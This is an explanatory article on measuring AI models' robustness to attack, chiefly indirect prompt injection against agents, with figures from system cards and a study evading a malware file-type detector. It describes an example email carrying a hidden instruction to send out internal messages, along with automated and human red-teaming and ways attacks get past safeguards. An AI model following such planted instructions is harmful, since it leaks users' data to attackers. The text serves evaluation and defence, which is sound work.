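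The problem is most pressing for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. An agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, and an attacker can hide instructions in it, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), which describes the model's tests and limits, gives an example. An agent summarises an email that contains a hidden instruction to send out the company's recent internal messages. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instruction as though it came from the user.

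Such attacks are called indirect because they arrive through third-party material. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the instructions of the company that runs the agent.

### What replaces ε, the label and the preprocessing

When no norm limits the attack, the tester has to specify where the attacker can write, what the attacker knows about the agent, what the attacker wants it to do and how many attempts are allowed. The tester also needs a judge, because an agent's behaviour has no single correct label. The judge can be a program that checks whether money moved or a file left the computer, or another language model that reads the record of what the agent did.

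A judge's mistakes distort low rates most. Suppose the true success rate is p, and the judge misses a share m of the successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures. The measured rate is then

> p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If the judge misses 10% of successful attacks (m) and counts 1% of failed attacks as successes (f), a true success rate of 31.5% is measured as 29.0%, and a true rate of 0.5% is measured as 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. A safeguard that cut successful attacks by a factor of 63 would therefore appear to cut them by a factor of 20. When successes are rare, a person can read every attack the judge counted as successful and remove the false positives.

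The tester also has to decide what counts as an attempt. Suppose 1,000 pages contain planted instructions, and an agent opens 400 of them and obeys the instructions on 40. The attack success rate is 10% if the tester counts only the pages the agent opened, and 4% if the tester counts all 1,000. An agent that often fails to reach the pages looks safer on the second measure. For its browser test of Opus 4.8, Anthropic counted only the planted instructions that the model viewed.

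The software around a language model prepares its input, much as preprocessing does for images. It adds a system prompt, which holds the product's standing instructions, and puts each message into a chat template, whose markers separate the user's words from web pages and tool output. A tester who pastes a hostile page into the user's message therefore gives the model a different input from the one the product would produce, just as an attack on an image network's input can alter padding that no sensor can reach. Language models also usually choose each next word at random from weighted candidates, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next run. Always taking the most likely word makes test results repeatable but can miss failures that occur once in fifty runs of the real product.

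A comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how much standing instructions can matter. OpenAI gave agents office tasks with ambiguous instructions and many opportunities to do damage, but no attacker. It then repeated the test with a policy specifying when the agent should stop and ask for approval. Harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. Sol's rate of harmful outcomes was more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times Astra's with it.

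### Safeguards on and off

For the browser test, professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) developed injections for 129 web environments, with ten attempts allowed in each. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with thinking, where the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and without it. The safeguards were mainly probes, small detectors that check the model's internal state for signs of an injected instruction.

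| Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser | Successful attempts | Environments with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking, no safeguards | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| With thinking, safeguards on | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Without thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% | 46.5% |
| Without thinking, safeguards on | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 31.5% and 0.5% figures are both correct, but they describe different systems. According to VentureBeat, 0.5% applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and developers who use the model through its API don't get the protections built into those products. For a company that builds its own browser agent through the API, 31.5% is the better starting estimate until it has tested its own safeguards.

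The attack success rate also depends on the version of the safeguards. In a test of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured a rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with its original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published two months after the Opus 4.8 card, repeats the 31.5% rate for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. With a newer set of safeguards called auto mode, the rate is 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an injection that gets past the probes must also get past the classifier.

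Safeguards helped much less on other surfaces (the kinds of environment an agent works in). With thinking on, they lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer use, where the agent operates a graphical desktop. The number of desktop scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts rose from seven to eight out of 14, though Anthropic traced the increase to a single successful attempt.

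None of these figures measures how well the safeguards would hold up against someone who set out to defeat them. The red-teamers found the browser injections by attacking Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the other models. Anthropic does not describe any attempt to adapt them to Opus 4.8's probes. The 0.5% is therefore mainly evidence about attackers who reuse injections that worked on another model. The tests of JPEG compression with attacks that ignored it have a similar limitation.

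Safeguards can also hide large differences between models. With auto mode, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Mythos 5 in any of the 129 environments. Without it, the success rates were 3.70% for Opus 5, 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5. An attacker who found a way past auto mode would therefore succeed far more often against Mythos 5 than against Sonnet 5. Even with auto mode, the failure rate in similar environments could still be as high as about 2.3%, by the 3/n rule for tests with no successful attacks.

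A filter that blocked every web page would have an attack success rate of zero, so the tester also has to run ordinary tasks and count how often the safeguards interrupt them. This count is the counterpart of an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. In coding, with thinking and safeguards on, the attack success rate rose from 0.43% for Opus 4.7 to 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic calls this a slight regression and considers the new balance between robustness and false alarms better, but a nearly fivefold increase is hard to judge without the false-alarm rates.

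### Thinking, surface and the origin of the attacks

Turning on thinking made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in the browser, where the attack success rate rose from 17.8% to 31.5%, but harder to attack in coding, where it fell from 17.44% to 7.03%. For Opus 5, thinking changed the rate by less than one percentage point on every surface. Because thinking can raise or lower the rate, it is safest to test the setting the product will use, or both settings if users can switch.

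The table gives success rates per attempt with thinking on and safeguards off, from the Opus 5 card.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |

The several-fold difference between browsers and code along a row could come from the surface, the attacker or both, because the tests used different attackers. In coding and computer use, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts in each scenario, while the browser attacks came from people.

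Comparisons within a column are more reliable, and they show that a model's robustness on one surface is a poor predictor of its robustness on another. Sonnet 5 led in coding and in the browser but came third in computer use. Mythos 5 was almost as robust as Sonnet 5 in coding, but in the browser it was almost as weak as the worst model.

A stronger attacker can greatly change the measured attack success rate. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in coding had a 0% success rate, even after 200 attempts. In computer use, attacks on the same model succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. By May, the attacker Shade could no longer find successful coding attacks on Anthropic's newest models, so Gray Swan and Anthropic trained a stronger version of it on Opus 4.6 and other past models. The new version succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against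 Opus 4.8. Much of the change came from the stronger attacker, but a reader comparing the two system cards would think that coding agents had become less safe. Anthropic warns against that comparison.

Measured robustness also depends on which model the attackers used to develop their attacks. In the browser, the attack success rate was 40.0% against Opus 4.7 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, but Opus 4.7 was the more robust of the two in coding (2.34%) and computer use (0.46%). The browser injections came from a search against Opus 4.7, so they were selected for its weaknesses, and a search against Opus 4.8 might have produced a higher figure than 31.5%. Selection does not explain all the differences between models, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate than either, at 50.7%, although the red-teamers did not target it. The attacker adapted in real time only during the original search against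 Opus 4.7, although VentureBeat describes the 31.5% as the result of such an attacker.

### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 14% over 15 attempts and 63% over 100. A success rate that looks negligible can therefore matter a great deal if the attacker can keep trying.

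Published attack success rates usually rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. The Opus 5 card includes results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3.1% of the time at one attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% at 15 attempts, but the reported figure was 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from another Gray Swan benchmark, where the gap widens with more attempts.

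| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,130 attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, the same attacks | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, other benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, other benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding with thinking | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.99% | 57.5% |

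One reason is that scenarios differ in how easily they fail. Suppose that 22 out of 100 scenarios each give an attacker a 14% chance per attempt and the other 78 never fail. The average at one attempt is 3.1%, the same as Sol's. After 15 attempts, about 90% of the 22 weak scenarios have failed, which is about 20% of all scenarios. Further attempts can add only two more percentage points, because the other 78 scenarios never fail. Whenever scenarios differ, putting their average rate into the formula gives too high a result.

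The attempts may also depend on each other. If an attacker rewords the same idea 15 times, a model that resists the first version will probably resist the rest. If the attacker repeated one identical attack 15 times on a model without any randomness, the rate would stay at 3.1%, as for a single attempt. Sol's 20.0% lies between this and the 38% expected if the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard.

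The two totals alone cannot show how much each cause contributes, but counts for each scenario are more informative. In the coding test, the 7.03% for Opus 4.8 corresponds to about 560 successes in 8,000 attempts, all in 23 of the 40 scenarios. About 12% of attempts succeeded in those 23, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 17. Either those 17 are much safer, or Shade kept trying ideas that don't work in them. Testing those 17 with a different attacker would help show which explanation is right.

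The two measures can also show different amounts of progress. In coding, the success rate per attempt fell twelvefold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, from 7.03% to 0.56%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 23 to 13. The measures rank Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in opposite order. Attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded a third as often per attempt as attacks on Opus 4.8, but they succeeded at least once in 24 scenarios rather than 23.

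The better measure depends on the threat model. The success rate within 200 attempts describes a patient attacker with one target. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment and risk detection with each attempt. The rate per attempt is more relevant when one planted page can reach many agents. At 0.08% per attempt, 10,000 visits by agents would lead to eight successful attacks on average, even if the visits aren't independent. This calculation assumes a typical page, and a particular page might succeed against nearly every agent or none.

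### Fixed attacks and attackers that respond

A fixed set of attacks costs little to run and gives every model the same test, but it goes out of date. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, whose attacks people had developed against older models, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking on only 9.6% of the time within 100 attempts. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests because recent models nearly always passed. A high score on old attacks can also mislead. In 2025, researchers defeated twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one, though most of the defences had seemed almost unbreakable in their designers' own tests.

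*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML conference in 2026, compares a single attack with a longer exchange. In each of 21 scenarios, one language model attacks another for up to 15 rounds, changing its approach after reading the replies. The defending model starts each round as a new conversation, with no memory of earlier rounds. The success rate was 0 to 1% when only the first round counted and 8.3 to 19.0% over 15 rounds.

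Some of that increase would probably have occurred without any adaptation, because 15 rounds give the attacker 15 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the formula gives 14% for an attacker who learns nothing from the replies. Even a measured first-round rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, because the benchmark's 945 transcripts include only 315 for each defending model, assuming the trials are independent. Fifteen separate opening attacks would be a fairer baseline than one. The measured 19.0% is higher than repeated attempts at 1% would explain, which suggests that adapting helped, at least against the weakest model.

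The benchmark gives clearer evidence for using more than one attacker. Pooling the attacks of three language models uncovered up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of the three found alone. AutoAttack likewise combines four attacks because one can succeed where another fails.

Jain and colleagues also found that models with similar overall failure rates failed in different scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 8.3% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 11.1%, a difference the researchers do not treat as meaningful. Each model ran each scenario 15 times, and in one scenario Opus 4.6 failed nine times (60%) and GPT-5.4 once (7%). That scenario accounts for about a third of all Opus 4.6's failures. Agreement between the model rankings in different scenarios was 0.21, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. For a company whose product resembles one of the scenarios,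 that scenario's result may be more useful than the average, although 15 runs leave a wide margin of sampling error.

The label "adaptive" covers several kinds of test. The Opus 5 card uses it for the coding results, but in that test Shade was trained on earlier models and Anthropic then transferred it to Opus 5. The low 0.56% may partly reflect differences between Opus 5 and those earlier models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had also run a one-week contest in which people attacked the model directly without knowing which model it was. Anthropic was still preparing an equivalent contest for Opus 5 when it published the card.

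OpenAI's fixed test of Astra uses jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model give harmful help that it would normally refuse. Half the prompts come from an attacker that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. This half serves the same purpose as the attacks that a tester of image classifiers holds back for the final check.

### Figures from different developers

The three variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol, Terra and Luna, rank in opposite orders on two tests. The first row below comes from OpenAI's own tests, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the second from the Opus 5 card.

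| Success rate of indirect injections | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacker, average per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan's 1,130 attacks, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

OpenAI also used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to generate attacks for training the GPT-5.6 models to resist injections. Testing them with GPT-Red is like testing a PGD-trained classifier with PGD, and may miss differences between the variants that unfamiliar attacks would reveal. The three rates in the first row are within a percentage point of each other, while Luna's rate in the second row is more than twice Sol's. The second row is therefore more useful for choosing between the variants.

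Astra's improvement over Sol also differs between tests. OpenAI found that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 3.77% against Sol, an 18-fold improvement. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rates within 15 attempts were 8.5% and 27.0%, about a threefold improvement. Training against GPT-Red and the number of attempts may each explain part of the difference. Opus 5's improvement in coding also looked much smaller when Anthropic counted scenarios instead of attempts.

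Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% both come from Gray Swan and cover 15 attempts, but the attack sets and safeguards differed. OpenAI's figure for Astra is based on 1,810 attacks, and the figure in the Opus 5 card on 1,130. Sol scored 27.0% on the larger set and 20.0% on the smaller one, so the larger set is probably harder, which puts Astra at a disadvantage. However, Astra was tested with safeguards on and Opus 5 without them, which favours Astra. These figures therefore don't show how large the gap would be under equal conditions.

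Other pairs of results are even harder to compare. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963 for resisting known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. VentureBeat warns against comparing this score with Opus 4.8's 31.5%. Subtracting 0.963 from 1 gives a failure rate of 3.7%, but the attacks and the attack surface still differ.

A team choosing between two models can avoid most of these problems by running both inside its own agent, with the same system prompt, tools, safeguards, judge and number of attempts. A shared set of saved attacks is a reasonable start, provided the team knows which models the attacks came from. The team should then spend equal effort on new attacks against each model and combine the results scenario by scenario.

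## Reporting the results with the released model

A company that adopts a released model usually sees a robustness score without the test inputs and attack code used to produce it. To judge whether the score applies to its own product, the company needs to know which system the developer attacked, what the attacker could change and how much effort went into the attack. Anyone repeating the test needs the same details in full.

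### A specimen report

LeafCheck is an invented classifier that names the disease on a photographed leaf. The figures in its report are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | LeafCheck 2.3, weights file dated 14 August 2026, with its checksum |
| Preprocessing | Read an 8-bit colour file of 512 × 512 pixels; shrink it to 224 × 224 with Pillow's bilinear method (version number given); divide by 255; subtract 0.5; divide by 0.25 |
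| Point of attack | The original file, before any preprocessing |
| Budget and goal | Each colour value may change by up to 4/255 (ℓ∞); any wrong label counts |
| Attacker's knowledge | Weights and preprocessing |
| Attacker's effort | APGD with cross-entropy and with targeted DLR, 100 steps and five restarts each, with gradients through the resizer; Square Attack with 5,000 queries |
| Sample | 2,000 photographs, drawn at random from a set that played no part in development |
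| Result | 1,820 correct without attack (91.0%); 1,040 correct after all attacks (52.0%, 95% interval 49.8 to 54.2%) |
| Checks | A separate program confirmed every failure from the saved files; doubling the steps broke two more photographs, which the result includes; accuracy fell to zero with an unlimited budget; the attack succeeded on 98% of the images with planted adversarial examples |
| Safeguards | None in the test; the product accepts 50 photographs a day from each account |
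| Not tested | Rotation, stickers on the leaf, other norms, other resizers |

The checksum, a short code computed from the weights file, lets users confirm that they have the version the developer tested. The counts let them work out figures that the developer left out. For example, the attack made LeafCheck mislabel 780 of the 1,820 photographs it had labelled correctly, so the attack's success rate was 42.9%.

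If the developer also lists which 1,040 photographs survived the original attacks, other testers can build on the result. A new attack that breaks 30 of them lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy to 50.5%, even if it does worse than the original attacks overall.

Now suppose that the developer leaves out the preprocessing line. Three testers download the weights and run the same attacks with a budget of 4/255:

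- Amira happens to choose the same resizer as the developer and measures 52%.
- Ben uses a resizer that copies single pixels, and measures 45%. Pillow computes neighbouring pixels of the small image from overlapping patches of the photograph, so an attacker can't set them independently. Ben's resizer removes that obstacle.
- Chloe applies the budget after normalisation, so her attack can change each colour value by only 1/255 in the picture. She measures 79%.

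All three could truthfully report robust accuracy "at 4/255 under ℓ∞". The line stating where the attack was applied rules out Chloe's version, but nothing that remains in the report distinguishes the 52% result from the 45% result. A company that chose Ben's resizer for its speed would quote a score seven points too high for its product.

### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard document for released models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Their model card has nine sections, which cover the model, its intended use, the conditions that may affect its performance, the measures used, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical questions, and any remaining warnings and advice. They filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic comments (*Aspirations and Practice of Model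 Documentation*, 2022).

Their main concern was fairness, and none of the nine sections deals specifically with attacks. But they wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and separate reporting also suits adversarial tests. An average can hide poor performance for one group, or one kind of environment in which an agent is easy to attack.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, found that cards had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. Developers may therefore have a commercial reason to publish a card, though not necessarily to include an unflattering test in it.

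System cards for large language models also describe safeguards and tests of the model as an agent, and they can be long. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 was 212 pages and that the one for Opus 4.8, less than four months later, was 244. A card's length is a poor guide to how much it reveals about any one risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers dozens of evaluations but has only two sentences and a one-row table on prompt injection.

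### What a single score leaves out

The row gives scores for resisting known injections through connectors. GPT-5.1 scored 0.649, GPT-5.2 scored 0.971, GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.963. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, failures rose from 0.2% with GPT-5.4 to 3.7% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave no sample size, confidence interval or number of attempts with these scores, and did not comment on the drop.

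OpenAI did not state the sample size, but the scores give a rough minimum. One failure in n attempts gives a score of 1 − 1/n, which rounds to 0.998 only if n is at least 400. If OpenAI marked every attempt as a pass or a fail and ran the same test on both models, it made at least 400 attempts on each. With exactly 400, a score of 0.963 means about 15 failures and has a margin of error of ±1.9 percentage points. The drop is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, unless many of the attacks were near-copies of each other.

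In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called the analysis inadequate and argued that a score of 99.8% was too high for a realistic test. Later results support that objection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) added a test of search and function-calling with stronger attacks in largely the same format. GPT-5.4 scored 0.697 on the new test, compared with 0.998 on connectors.

The July card also lists GPT-5.5 with a connector score of 1.000 instead of the earlier 0.963. That cuts the failure rate from 3.7% to less than 0.05%, a larger change than OpenAI's warning covers, which is that figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may vary slightly from those in earlier cards. OpenAI may have changed the model, the attacks or the way it judged success, and the two tables don't show which. Someone comparing GPT-5.5 with another model would need to know which version the 1.000 describes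 and whether that version is the one on sale.

### Disclosures from four developers

Anthropic breaks its results down by surface, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on, and has published sample sizes for some tests. In the browser test of Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models, each rate came from about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The 1.4% rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards therefore has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, or more if attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together.

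VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection by spring 2026:

| Developer | What it tested | Attacks | Repeated attempts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | Automated attacker, professional red-teamers, one-week contest | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Known attacks | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No figures published | – | – |
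| Meta, LlamaFirewall | Safeguards, on 97 tasks from the public benchmark AgentDojo | Attacks from the benchmark | No |

Meta's LlamaFirewall safeguards lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. That reduction comes from the protection around the model, so a company that runs Meta's models without LlamaFirewall can't expect the same rate. VentureBeat sensibly advises buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested.

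Fuller disclosure can make a developer look worse. Anthropic's rate of 31.5% for browser attacks without safeguards was the highest headline figure in VentureBeat's comparison, while Google published no rate. A buyer who picks the lowest published figure rewards developers for running easy tests or no tests.

The stated reasons for some choices are reasonable. OpenAI tests jailbreaks without its production safeguards to measure one layer of protection at a time, and it says the additional safeguards make real attacks much harder. It also calls those jailbreak results directional rather than definitive, because it is still changing the test. The results therefore don't measure ChatGPT's failure rate.

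OpenAI has since disclosed more. According to TechRepublic, it added results from its automated attacker to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, almost four weeks after publishing the card. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the number of attacks and attempts in Gray Swan's test, and 95% confidence intervals for its fixed set of jailbreaks. It no longer runs the connector test or the harder July test, which it considers saturated. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 0.910 on the harder test in July, so a last result for Astra would have been informative.

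Future cards may be easier to compare if developers draw their attacks from a common source. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition in indirect prompt injection. Their team included staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. Developers who use the same attacks still have to say which version of the attack set they ran and which safeguards were on.

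Even a well-documented result can lose its conditions when other people repeat it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. The article says that this applies to Anthropic's own software, but the headline doesn't. Without the safeguards, the rate was 3.70%. Developers can reduce this risk by always quoting the two figures together.

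### One name, several versions

A model's name may not identify the system that a developer tested. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but kept the July version in ChatGPT Work and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August release, distinguishes the two versions by month. Someone who knows only that a product runs "GPT-5.6 Sol" can't tell which card applies.

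OpenAI also ran the August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings available in the product, because most people use those. Someone who chooses more reasoning in ChatGPT is using the same version at a setting those tests did not cover.

Developers also need a visible way to correct mistakes. The Astra card opens with a dated change log, which OpenAI started six days after publication. An entry for 22 September records new scores on a health benchmark, because the original test had been misconfigured. Without the log, a reader who had saved the old scores would see that they had changed but not know why. A similar entry for GPT-5.5's connector score would have explained the change from 0.963 to 1.000.

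### Released weights and the Magika study

Publishing a model's weights gives anyone the access needed for a white-box attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies the consequences for Magika, a small Google network that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to help decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment for malware. Google had released Magika as open source, and Gmail was running the same weights.

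The researchers worked with Gmail's permission and sent malicious files only to themselves. They changed a few bytes in each file without breaking it. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases for each of the seven common formats they tried. One of their malicious files then passed Gmail's whole detection system because it never reached the right scanner.

Magika's developers had said publicly that they did not design it to resist attacks. Gmail adopted it because it identified many file types more accurately than older tools, and for those types Gmail's security came to depend on Magika's robustness. Publishing a limitation therefore helps only if the people who build the model into a larger system act on it.

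Nasr and colleagues then tested whether Google could publish one model and deploy a different one. Retraining the same design from a different random start reduced the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from about 90% to 35%. But attackers could train several substitute models and look for changes that fooled all of them, which made the attack much more effective again.

Changing the preprocessing gave a similar result. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers built a variant that read from slightly different places, and attacks computed on a single substitute model worked on it much less often. Using up to 4,096 substitutes, each reading from different places, raised the success rate above 90%. Secret preprocessing gives little protection when there are few plausible options to try, and an attacker could also narrow them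 down by sending test files and observing the outputs, as attackers did with image resizers.

Google's eventual solution, which has far more options, scrambles the selected bytes with a secret key, using one round of AES encryption, before they enter the network. The researchers trained 512 substitute networks with other keys, but their attacks succeeded only 20% of the time when they changed 50 bytes. They suspect that some of those successes were ordinary errors, since changing many bytes at random can also cause them.

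The defence protects against attacks prepared on the published model, but someone with the deployed weights and key, or with enough queries, could still succeed. More rounds of scrambling made the network much less accurate, and Nasr and colleagues do not know whether the method would suit tasks with subtler patterns. They also concede that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Malware works just as well with 1,000 harmless bytes changed as with 50, so the 20% does not apply to an attacker who ignores the limit on changed bytes.

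A developer in this position needs to report a white-box score for the published model. For the deployed variant, the developer needs to report results against attacks built on the published model and attacks that query the variant directly. A white-box result for the variant would also show how robust it would be if the key leaked.

### Changes that users make

Users who download a model often alter it or its inputs. They may compress images, use a different resizer or quantise the network, which means rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Any of these changes can make the published score wrong for their version.

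A model needs a new robustness test after quantising. For example, a linear classifier has weights of 2.4, −3.4 and 1.4, a constant of −0.1 and an input of (0.5, 0.4, 0.6). The score is 0.58, and the ℓ∞ margin is 0.58/7.2, or about 0.08. Rounding the weights to 2, −3 and 1 lowers the score to 0.30 and the margin to 0.30/6, or 0.05. Both versions give the same label, so an accuracy test shows no difference, but an attack with a budget of 0.06 succeeds only on the rounded version.

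Rounding can also raise the margin for other inputs, so only a test can show the overall effect. If the quantised network also rounds its internal values, this may mask its gradients and cause a gradient attack to miss some failures. Running the adversarial examples saved from the original network on the quantised one takes little compute and can catch some of these.

Fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data) can change every weight in the model. If this training uses only ordinary images, nothing in it preserves the robustness gained from adversarial training. The user should therefore test the fine-tuned model again, as they would a new model.

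A user can change a language model system without changing the model's weights. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, than through the API without a system prompt. A developer who builds on the API has to supply and test such instructions.

Developers can't test every combination in advance, but they can publish the test itself, with its sample, attack settings and checking program, and list the changes that make the original score invalid. LeafCheck's users could then run the attack through their own resizer instead of guessing whether 52% still holds.

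### Better attacks and the cost of publishing detail

A score can also go out of date without any change to the model, because someone develops a stronger attack. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against GPT-5.1 on its own copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition. Human red-teamers had succeeded in 13% of the scenarios, and GPT-Red succeeded in 84%. A report based on the human attacks would have greatly understated how vulnerable GPT-5.1 was.

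The developer should report the date and strength of the attack beside the score, and say when it will repeat the test and where it will publish the new results. People keep using old copies of a downloadable model, so a warning about a new attack has to reach users who may never return to the original page.

Nobody can check the result without knowing the preprocessing, perturbation budget, attack settings and sample size. Publishing these details also helps attackers, but it usually reveals little that a determined attacker couldn't discover. Access to code makes checking easier too, as when Fort traced the excessive perturbations in his critics' attack to its restarts because he could examine their code.

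There can be good reason to withhold working attacks on a live product. Nasr and colleagues published the code for their defence, including the scrambling method, and kept only the key secret. They withheld their attack code because criminals could have used it to spread malware, but they invited universities to ask for access. A developer of an AI agent could likewise withhold successful injections from the public, give them to an independent tester and publish the results. Once the developer has fixed the weakness, there is less reason to withhold the attacks, though similar ones may still work on other companies' models.

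### Legal duties in the European Union

While EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matched the draft's requirements to entries in a model card, including the model's capabilities, limitations and results on standard benchmarks. The final Act goes further and explicitly mentions adversarial examples and adversarial testing.

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the testing procedures, test data and robustness metrics, and to include dated and signed test reports.

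Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing. Annex XI requires a detailed description of the evaluations and their results. It also requires, where applicable, a description of internal or external red-teaming and of adaptations such as fine-tuning.

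The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to follow in 2026 and 2027, but an amendment has postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

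The Act does not prescribe an attack, a value of ε or a pass mark. A provider could therefore document a weak test in full, and a regulator would have to judge whether the test reflected the state of the art. Providers must give the documentation in Annexes IV and XI to the authorities on request, but the Act does not require them to publish it. To learn how a general-purpose model performed under attack, most outsiders still depend on what its developer chooses to put in the system card.
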